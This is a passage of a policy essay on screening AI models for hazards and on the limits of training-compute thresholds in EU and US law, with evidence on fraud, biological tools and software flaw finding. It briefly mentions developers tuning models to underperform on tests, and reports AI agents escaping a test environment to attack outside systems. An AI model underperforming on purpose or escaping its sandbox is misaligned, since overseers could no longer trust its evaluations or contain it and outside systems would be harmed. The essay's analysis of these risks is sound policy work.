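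The regulator may also be able to make the screen more cautious. If the screen could catch all four hazardous models while flagging 25% of the harmless ones, the total cost would be about $250 million. Finding the fourth hazard would then cost an extra $194 million instead of $914 million, and the more cautious screen would be the best of the three policies in both epidemic cases.

A screen is useful only if it flags a larger share of hazardous models than of harmless ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a method would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If it would succeed against 90% of both, a failed attempt is no evidence either way.

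Kaur also shows that passing a test is weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds of the higher rate fall by only about a quarter. The full test in the example never makes a mistake, but a real one would be less reliable.

### When investigators are scarce

So far the example has assumed that the regulator can run as many full tests as it likes, which may not be true. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10²⁶, and warns that enforcement could strain governments' capacity. A law that also covered smaller models would apply to many more.

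Suppose the regulator can run only 20 full tests. If it picks 20 of the 51 flagged models at random, it will find about one of the three hazardous ones. A stricter screen might catch only two of four hazardous models but wrongly flag just 1% of the harmless ones. The regulator could then test all of the roughly 12 flagged models and find both hazardous ones, so it would find more hazardous models even though the screen misses more of them.

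Banks and regulators trying to detect money laundering face the same constraint. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* notes that they set their thresholds partly to limit alerts to a number investigators can handle. Bommasani and colleagues give a similar warning about AI accident reporting, because past reporting schemes in other fields sometimes had criteria so broad that they risked "drowning signal in noise".

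### When is a slower, better test worth the wait?

Hagiwara and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests of a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. One costs $5,000 and takes a year. The other costs $5 million, takes five years and leaves much less uncertainty about how toxic the chemical is.

In one scenario, the regulator acts only if it is confident that the risk exceeds a fixed target. If both tests gave results immediately, the slow test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion. But people remain exposed while the tests run, and the cost of waiting reduces the value of the slow test to $23.1 billion and the quick one to $28.9 billion. The difference in price between the tests is trivial by comparison.

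In another scenario, the regulator weighs costs against benefits and can act on what it already knows. Waiting five years for the slow test then leaves society about $2.3 billion worse off than deciding immediately. But if controlling the chemical could cost twice as much, the slow test becomes worthwhile, because regulating a harmless chemical would be a more expensive mistake. The slow test is most useful when the risk is neither very high nor very low, since a rough answer is enough at the extremes.

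The US Environmental Protection Agency has since applied this method to a real choice between a five-day animal study and a two-year rodent study. Its *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* found the quicker, less certain study preferable in most of the scenarios considered.

These results apply best to models already in use, where people remain at risk during the test. If the developer must wait for the result before releasing a model, the test does not prolong the danger, but it delays every harmless model in the group. That delay is part of C and is another reason to reserve slow tests for models that a quick test has flagged.

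### Does a large enough loss justify covering everything?

The inequality puts no upper limit on L, so a larger possible loss always justifies wider coverage. If L is ten times larger, a duty is worth imposing on a group in which hazardous models are ten times rarer. Critics can object that this would extend regulation too far. Suppose the expected loss from a hazardous model were $10 trillion and a duty costing $1 million would avert a tenth of it. The duty would be worth imposing on any group in which more than one model in a million is hazardous. A regulator could not prove that translation software falls below that rate, so it would apparently have to test that software too.

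One reply is that a possible harm justifies a duty only if the duty would help avert it. If nobody can describe how a translation model might cause a catastrophe, nobody knows what to test for, and the duty may do almost nothing to avert the harm, however large that harm would be. This reply only narrows the objection, because a general test might reveal a danger that nobody expected.

Another reply is that the same money could find more hazards if it were spent on screening more models. The $970 million needed to test every model in the example would pay for screening 17 groups of the same size and composition, which would find 51 hazardous models instead of four. If the budget is fixed, the regulator should look for the policy that finds the most hazards per dollar. A larger L does not change which policy that is, because it increases the value of every discovery equally. But budgets are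 not always fixed, since developers could pay for the tests, and a legislature that believed in a $10 trillion loss should be willing to hire more examiners.

Caution can also have very large costs. The National Academies chapter notes that the case for erring on the side of caution assumes that resources are not a constraint, that little of value is lost, and that removing a suspected hazard creates no significant new risks. A duty that delayed a model for designing vaccines might lead to deaths, and C would then be far more than $1 million. The chapter adds that a ban is usually harder to justify than a partial reduction in use, because people give up the least valuable uses first.

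These replies are weakest for groups with a known route to catastrophe. When each discovery prevents a loss of $2.2 billion, testing all 970 models is better than relying on the 5% screen, and only a better screen would change that. The replies are stronger when coverage extends to groups where hazards are rarer. If the next group down contained 10,000 models and only one was hazardous, testing them all would cost $10 billion to prevent a $2.2 billion loss.

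## How well does a fixed compute figure track danger?

Legislators have adopted training compute as an easy way to screen models. Its value depends on whether models above the chosen figure are more likely to be hazardous than models below it, and whether that stays true as developers change how they build models.

### The figures in law

Most of these laws use a figure of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond FLOPs*, a survey by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, describes the American laws. Heim and Koessler set out the duties under the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order.

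| Law | Figure (FLOP) | Status | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | A presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-teaming. |
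| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Safety and transparency duties. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | 10²⁶, plus a compute cost above $100 million | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety and reporting duties. |
| US Treasury rule on investment in China | 10²⁵ and 10²³ | Took effect in January 2025 | A ban on certain investments above the higher figure, and a duty to report certain investments above the lower one. |

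Breaches of the European duties have carried penalties only since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over a larger or smaller number. Heim and Koessler inferred a reason from the compute used by the most advanced models at the time. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the American figure would apply only to future models. The European figure already covered a handful, including GPT-4 by outside estimates. Researchers had not found that danger begins at either figure. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote the Commission's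 explanation that the capabilities of models above its figure are "not yet well enough understood".

### Why compute tells a regulator something

Heim and Koessler connect compute to danger in three steps. First, more training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the data it is tested on. Researchers have measured this relationship many times and describe it with formulas called scaling laws. Second, a model with lower loss tends to be better at practical tasks, though some abilities appear to arrive in jumps. Third, a more capable model tends to pose more risk, because it can do more harm if misused and more people come to rely on it.

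Each of the three links between compute and risk loses some information. If, to use invented figures, each link had a strong correlation of 0.8 and the errors at the links were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy". Much of the remaining variation depends on things that no measurement of the model would reveal, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or software companies can respond.

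Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but regulators can still use it to decide which models to examine first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, concedes that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. But it argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a dangerous ability that no model yet has will probably appear among them first. This argument holds even if compute ranks some models incorrectly, as long as the newest abilities appear in models near the top of the ranking.

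The other advantages are practical. For the standard kind of language model, developers can estimate training compute in advance with a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European figure. With 17 trillion tokens it would take slightly more than 10²⁵. The developer therefore knows in advance which duties it will face, and a regulator can require protection against theft while training is still under way.

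Compute is also hard to game in one respect, because a developer that cuts training compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can tune a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test should detect.

Finally, a high figure spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million, and for 10²⁵ FLOP about $7 million. But this protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $7 million after about seven years.

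SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as signed added a cost floor of $100 million to their compute thresholds. The policy writer Dean Ball observed in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that such a floor raises the effective compute threshold as chips get cheaper. By Heim and Koessler's figures, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 and would buy ten times as much seven years later. The floor keeps small developers exempt, but it also exempts any dangerous model once training it costs less than $100 million.

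### Can anyone check the figure?

Heim and Koessler also count it as an advantage that outsiders could verify a model's compute without access to the developer's data or methods, but so far this is mostly hypothetical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own reports, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

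Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Classifiers trained on data such as power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against a customer who disguises the work. Chips with tamper-resistant meters that count the chips' operations would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

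A developer could also divide one training run among several data centres so that no single company sees the total. Ball pointed out that if a rule required cloud companies to identify customers above a compute figure, evaders would know exactly how small to make each part. He also noted that training across distant sites is technically hard, and he thought it unlikely that a run would be spread over millions of personal devices, the most extreme version.

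These limits matter less if crossing the figure triggers only a modest duty. Heim and Koessler, who would use compute only to choose models for closer scrutiny, compare a compute threshold to the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires a risk assessment from any online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, even though platforms do not suddenly become harmful at that size. According to *Beyond Training*, Pistillo and colleagues similarly defend compute thresholds as a practical tool that needs to be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release.

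### The objections of 2024

Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support a fixed number. Small models were overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, on a public leaderboard. Aya 23 8B likewise outperformed BLOOM, which had more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker attributed much of the progress to cleaner training data and better training methods.

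These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure model size in parameters and the legal thresholds are set in operations. By the approximation above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²³. So a small model that beats a large one may have had more training compute. Hooker's other evidence is harder to dismiss. The best leaderboard scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose rapidly over time, and methods that need less data for the same result reduce the compute required.

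She also argued that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will emerge at a given scale, so a legislature cannot know whether it has set the threshold in the right place. Heim and Koessler accept this uncertainty but see it as a reason to examine the next and largest models. The disagreement is partly about what crossing the threshold should trigger. Not knowing where danger begins is a good reason not to impose expensive precautions at 10²⁵ FLOP, but a much weaker reason not to require notification.

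In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Ball objected to compute thresholds because of developers' incentives. American banking law applies stricter rules to banks above a certain size, which works tolerably because banks generally want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost that developers want to reduce even without regulation. If a government kept raising its threshold to match the largest models, Ball argued, smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities below it. If it left the threshold unchanged, it would eventually regulate much of the industry.

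Ball thought that the first option would achieve little because the largest companies already tested their models thoroughly. But that testing was voluntary, so a legal duty would still matter if a company changed its practice. He was also willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs, a position close to that of Heim and Koessler, who would add testing.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, writing after SB 53 and the RAISE Act had passed, also warn that a developer might stop training just below the figure to avoid regulation, and release a model more prone to error than it would have been with further training. In the example above, the developer would only have to use 15 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn still do not want to replace the number with a qualitative test, which they think would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

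### More models cross the line each year

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports that, by April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed the European figure of 10²⁵ FLOP and two had passed the American figure of 10²⁶. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the European figure (90% range: 103 to 306) and 81 above the American one (45 to 148). It also forecasts that the number of new models passing each figure will grow every year.

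The forecast starts with the total compute available for AI, assumed to grow about fourfold a year. It then assigns a share to training and divides that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The number of models that the AI Act will cover could be lower than the result, because some will never be on sale in Europe, or higher, because companies that modify existing models may also fall under the law and the underlying database lists only notable models.

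Whether this growth is a fault in the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. The AI Act defines the relevant abilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target, which means that the figure has to rise as the leading models grow. By 2028, most models above 10²⁵ FLOP will be far behind the leaders. If 10²⁵ FLOP were instead the point at which models become dangerous, a law that covered all 165 models above it would be working as intended.

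A government that regulates models as a precaution, because it does not yet understand them, also has a reason to raise the compute threshold once it understands them. If several years of testing show that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP are harmless, continuing to test every new one wastes money.

The Commission can change the figure itself through a delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief national governments that September on plans to change it. France and Germany wanted a higher figure, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶ FLOP, with periodic review. An internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU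 Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

By April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. The European Union amended the AI Act in July, but its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes Articles 50 and 56 and not Article 51, which contains the threshold. *Beyond Training*, dated September 2026, still lists 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

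This rule should be about as easy to revise as a rule can be, since one institution can do it by changing one number. Yet more than a year after that institution planned to brief governments on an update, the number had not changed. The economic case for rules assumes that somebody will do the work of keeping them current, which the power to revise them does not guarantee.

### The same ability takes less compute

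Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. By then, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that originally covered every model with that ability would miss those trained with between 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

It is uncertain how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that measured the rate, and no agreement on which measure of performance to use. If the requirement starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, it would fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴ after two years at twofold a year, or to 10²³ at tenfold a year. A fixed threshold becomes underinclusive at either rate, but a regulator would have far longer to react at the slower one.

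Improvements made after the main training run add to the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Someone may discover such an improvement after a model has been classified and released. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for this by setting the compute figure about ten times lower than they otherwise would. If the compute needed to reach a given capability also falls threefold a year, that alone would use up a tenfold margin in about 25 months.

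Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve, but this would bring in developers it was supposed to spare. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $800,000 in 2024 and would cost about $400,000 two years later, which many start-ups and some university laboratories could afford. They describe a possible dilemma in which better methods are a reason both to lower the threshold, because dangerous abilities take less compute, and to raise it, because more small developers can reach any given ability.

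They add that the rate at which required compute falls is only an upper limit on how fast a regulator might need to lower the figure, because defences can also improve. If software companies use AI to find and repair their own flaws, a model that could have caused serious damage two years earlier may have little left to attack. Someone would have to check each hazard separately, however, since repairing software does not protect people from a biological virus.

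The AI Act tells the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this may reflect a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more people afford to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, which affects how many developers the law covers and how much work the regulator has, but they don't make such a model any more dangerous.

### Thresholds that move with the largest models

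A relative threshold avoids the growing caseload that a fixed one creates. The law could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that this would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number.

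In 2024, Hooker similarly proposed setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, and ranking models by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. A percentile needs a careful definition of which models count, because the top 1% of 1,000 models is ten, while the top 1% of 10,000 is a hundred. If developers released thousands of trivial models, the threshold would fall and cover more of the serious ones.

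A relative threshold is less predictable than a fixed one because a developer planning a training run does not know how large its competitors' runs will be, and competitors may keep this secret. The government could solve this by publishing a figure each January that applies to every run begun that year. The threshold would then still be a rule in Kaplow's sense.

The greater problem is that a relative threshold moves away from any fixed level of danger. Suppose that the largest model today took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵, and that both the fixed and the relative threshold start at 10²⁵. Suppose also that the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold each year, roughly its rate since 2010, while the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year.

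| | Compute needed for the ability | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

After two years, a developer could build a model with the dangerous ability using 1/9 of the compute needed to reach the fixed threshold, or 1/144 of the compute needed to reach the relative one. Ball's first option, raising the figure to match the largest models, has the same result as the relative threshold.

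A relative threshold suits a law meant to find new abilities early. A fixed threshold works better, though it still misses some models, for a law meant to control an ability already known to be dangerous. The AI Act uses a fixed threshold even though its aim is to find new abilities early. A legislature could use a relative threshold to decide which models to test for unknown dangers, but once the tests found a dangerous ability, it would need another way to cover later models that acquired the same ability with less compute.

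### Compute spent when a model runs

Fixed and relative thresholds both classify a model by how much compute its developer used to train it, but users can make the same model more capable by using more compute each time they run it.

The simplest way to use extra compute is to try repeatedly. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a working attack on a piece of software, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one. This helps an attacker only if it is easy to tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker can quickly test an attack on a copy of the software, but cannot quickly test the design of a virus. Models can also use extra compute to reason for longer before answering, which does not require the user to recognise success.

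In late 2024, soon after OpenAI released two early models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and o1-mini, Ball thought that neither would probably have counted as a covered model under SB 1047. The bill was meant for the next generation of leading models, and he thought it was becoming outdated before it could become law.

*Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. But in August 2024, a month before o1 appeared, Heim and Koessler wrote that improvements after the main training run were unlikely to let a model match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They also noted that some of these improvements work better on larger models. If that holds for compute at run time, the models with the most training compute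 may remain the most capable, and a relative threshold would still identify them. It would miss a model far below the threshold that becomes dangerous when someone runs it for long enough.

Part of the problem is what counts as training. Developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, a stage after the main run in which the model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Heim and Koessler leave later stages out of the total because fine-tuning typically added only about 1% to the main run, but this reason becomes weaker as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. The European total includes later stages that take place before release, so it can capture the compute used to teach a model to reason, but not the compute the model uses when it reasons for users.

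If legislators added run-time compute to the total, the sum would mostly measure how much a model is used. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a billion people each use 1,000 tokens a day on a harmless chatbot with 100 billion parameters, they use about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, well above the European threshold. Someone who makes a million attempts at a cyberattack with the same model, at 10,000 tokens each, uses about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth as much.

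## Which dangerous models fall below a compute figure?

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model because the model never needed much compute, or because its developer found a way to use less. How much these misses matter depends on the kind of harm the model could cause. Harm can be widespread but bounded, with many incidents that each hurt a few people or one company, or catastrophic, with a single incident that could kill thousands of people or shut down critical infrastructure. Legislators wrote SB 1047 and the AI Act's duties on systemic risk mainly to address catastrophic harm.

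### Fraud and disinformation

The most detailed evidence on bounded harm comes from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026). Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, first measured how quickly the size a language model needs for a given level of performance is falling. Puri downloaded the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. To estimate the size needed to reach a given average at each date, Puri used the 25th percentile of the sizes of all the models that reached it, so that the estimate did not rely on a single unusually small model. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, and each test on its own showed a similar trend.

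This result covers only fairly modest abilities, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. A tenfold fall in size also may not mean a tenfold fall in training compute, because developers often train small models on more data. Still, these models are small relative to the European legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Puri counts a model as low-compute if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters, and by the usual approximation, a 30-billion-parameter model would need 56 trillion tokens of training data to reach that threshold.

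Puri then estimated the compute someone would need to run four kinds of harmful campaign with such models, basing the scale of each on past events:

- **Email fraud.** In 2015, criminals impersonated employees of Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, and took more than $46 million. The simulated version sends about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees.
- **Disinformation.** Around the Brexit referendum, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks.
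- **Sexual deepfakes.** People downloaded DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, more than 95,000 times in its first week in 2019. The simulation generates about 100,000 images.
- **Voice cloning.** A fully automated phone call needs one model to transcribe the victim's words, another to write a reply and a third to speak it in a cloned voice, all within a second or two.

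Puri measured how much computation small text, image and speech models require on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Puri then ran repeated simulations, varying the model's size and the number and length of messages. Puri multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for omitted steps, such as researching the victims, and divided the lower estimates by ten to allow for more efficient software.

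Much of the estimated range for every campaign fell within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed even the upper estimates. For example, by a rough calculation, a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 10,000 emails of 300 tokens each, which an A100 could perform in just over two minutes at its rated speed.

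These figures are for running models, so they are directly relevant to controls on access to chips but only indirectly relevant to training thresholds. They also rest on the assumption that small models are good enough for the job. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved this, but cites experiments that suggest it. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised fake faces from a model with fewer than a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

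How much the small models add is less clear. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit campaign took place before language models could have written the messages, so neither needed one. A small model makes such frauds and campaigns cheaper and easier to repeat. Voice cloning and DeepNude, however, do depend on AI.

All four campaigns involve limited harm. Ubiquiti's loss was less than a tenth of the $500 million that SB 1047 used to define a critical harm. Combined losses from many attacks can still be large. The FBI counted $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023, though only some of that fraud involved AI. Puri suggests that designing a deadly pathogen might also take very little compute, but the simulations do not test this.

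Puri also asked whether governments could lower their compute limits enough to stop such campaigns, and concluded that doing so would disrupt ordinary work. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins, for example, takes an estimated 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP. Harmful and harmless uses clearly overlap in the compute they need, so no compute limit can separate them. Puri's further claim that every ordinary workload examined needs more compute than every campaign seems too strong. Puri puts a day of filtering fraudulent emails for a company of 1,000 people at no more than 10¹⁵ FLOP, whereas even the smallest disinformation campaign in the simulation would take about 10¹⁶ at two operations per parameter per token.

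### Specialised biological models

Biological models may enable catastrophic harm even when they are trained with little compute. Some of these models design proteins or genetic sequences, and others predict how a pathogen will behave. Researchers use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but someone might misuse them to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. For example, one drug-discovery model generated toxic molecules when its developers rewarded toxicity as an experiment.

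*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes 1,196 models released since September 2024. The group could estimate training compute for only a small share of them, and those estimates range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. At rated speed, one A100 GPU could perform the smaller amount in about five minutes, and 1,000 A100s would take more than five weeks to perform the larger. The largest estimate is still only a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

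A legislature could set a lower figure for biology, as President Biden's executive order did. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training took more than 10²³ operations. That figure lapsed with the rest of the order. It would have covered only models near the top of the range of training compute that Epoch AI later found.

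Lowering the figure further would cover more models without necessarily picking out the dangerous ones. Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse. The case for a threshold depends on the link between compute and capability, which would then be weak for biological models.

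*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) similarly argues that controlling a narrow set of biological data may reduce risk more effectively, because such data is costly and takes expertise to produce. Its proposal starts from a list of data types that could make misuse easier. A RAND report published in August also recommended protecting biological tools and data sets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

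The largest biological models may eventually cross the general thresholds anyway. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the leading protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as chatbots learn from text, was growing 3.7-fold a year, with an uncertainty range from twofold to sixfold. At 3.7-fold a year, training compute would rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two years. More specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a tenth as much compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. In Europe, crossing the threshold would change little for either type, because the AI Act's duties and the Commission's power to designate models cover only general-purpose models.

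### How dangerous are these biological tools?

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have rated some of these models (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*). They defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools, and chose 57 leading ones for closer assessment. They gave each of the 57 a single score based on which of its abilities someone could misuse and how mature and available the tool was.

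RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need case-by-case assessment. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the red tools had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

If a red rating identifies a hazardous tool, 23% of the leading tools are hazardous. Nobody rated the other 1,074, so the share across the whole field could be as low as about 1%. A careful assessment is therefore far easier to justify for the leading tools. RAND identified them by what they do, without needing a compute figure. A rating is an expert judgement about potential misuse and does not show that anyone could cause an epidemic with the tool.

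Many of the tools have already been released and cannot be recalled. Zakaria reports that more than 60% of those with red ratings, or at least eight of the 13, are open source. Estimates for the wider field differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes most biological AI tools as open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, but Epoch AI found that only 23% of the models in its database had open weights, while 58% had open code for running them.

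Few developers of biological models take the kind of precautions that a threshold would trigger. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of the most advanced language models in its database, but in only 1.4% of the other biological models. Risk assessments before release were also rare, at 2.5% of all models. Two exceptions are Evo 2, which models genomes, and the open version of ESM3, which models proteins. Their developers removed certain pathogen sequences from the training data. Epoch AI warns that when a model's parameters are public, someone could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning it on the removed data.

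### Finding flaws in software

In cybersecurity, small models can already do some work that until recently only experts could do. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on finding 95 known flaws in eight widely used pieces of software. The five open-weight models found between 38 and 62 of the flaws, or 40% to 65%, in their best results over four attempts.

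The open models probably fall below the legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They use only 3 to 13 billion of their parameters for each token, and training compute in models built this way depends on that number. By the usual approximation, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which uses the most parameters per token, would have needed about 128 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Reinforcement learning after the main training run would add to the total compute.

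The test was easier than searching for unknown flaws, because the models received a short list of files that included the faulty one. They also produced three or four findings for every known flaw they identified, and a person would have to check every finding. The test also favours AI somewhat, because it includes only flaws that AISLE, the security company where the researchers work, had already found with its own AI system.

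The models' success depended heavily on the type of software. The median of the ten models found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. The JavaScript and PHP programs were applications such as a medical records system, where an attack could be serious for the organisations using it but the harm would usually be limited. The C programs included OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of the internet's traffic, so a severe flaw there could be catastrophic. The small models did worst on the programs where an attack could do the most harm, although they still found some of the flaws in them.

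A broader review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined what AI systems had achieved on real software. By October 2025, such systems could find flaws, prove them real and repair them without human help. Within months, open-weight models could find and prove flaws with a comparable level of independence. The review's scale measures how much of the work a person still has to do, and a system qualifies for a level if most of its results are correct, so two systems at the same level may differ greatly in how many flaws they find. Open-weight models can be large, so not all of this evidence concerns small models.

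Attackers do not seem to have gained much speed so far. Lbath and colleagues studied a decade of public records and found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and a growing share were severe. But the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack using it had not changed noticeably. Defenders use these models too, and disclosure is often how a flaw gets repaired.

### Are large models more dangerous?

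The worst hazards probably still come from models well above the thresholds. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of severe software flaws, to selected partners. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes it as much stronger at finding and exploiting flaws than any model then available to the public. Lbath and colleagues report that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment and attacked several outside systems. The evidence above includes no comparable incident with a small model.

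According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the most credible near-term role for open models is as components of a larger process, such as a first filter that picks out code for closer attention. Small models would then be useful to attackers with the skill to build the rest of the process, and much less useful to novices. A cheap model may also cost more overall if it produces many false leads.

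In biology, the threat may come from general models that can explain things to a person with little training. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that general models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Specialised tools are hard for non-experts to use, but general models may make them easier. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could carry out the first steps of using these tools and recommended further testing of the agents' ability to design things. If a general model operates a specialised one, a compute threshold would cover the general model but miss the specialised one.

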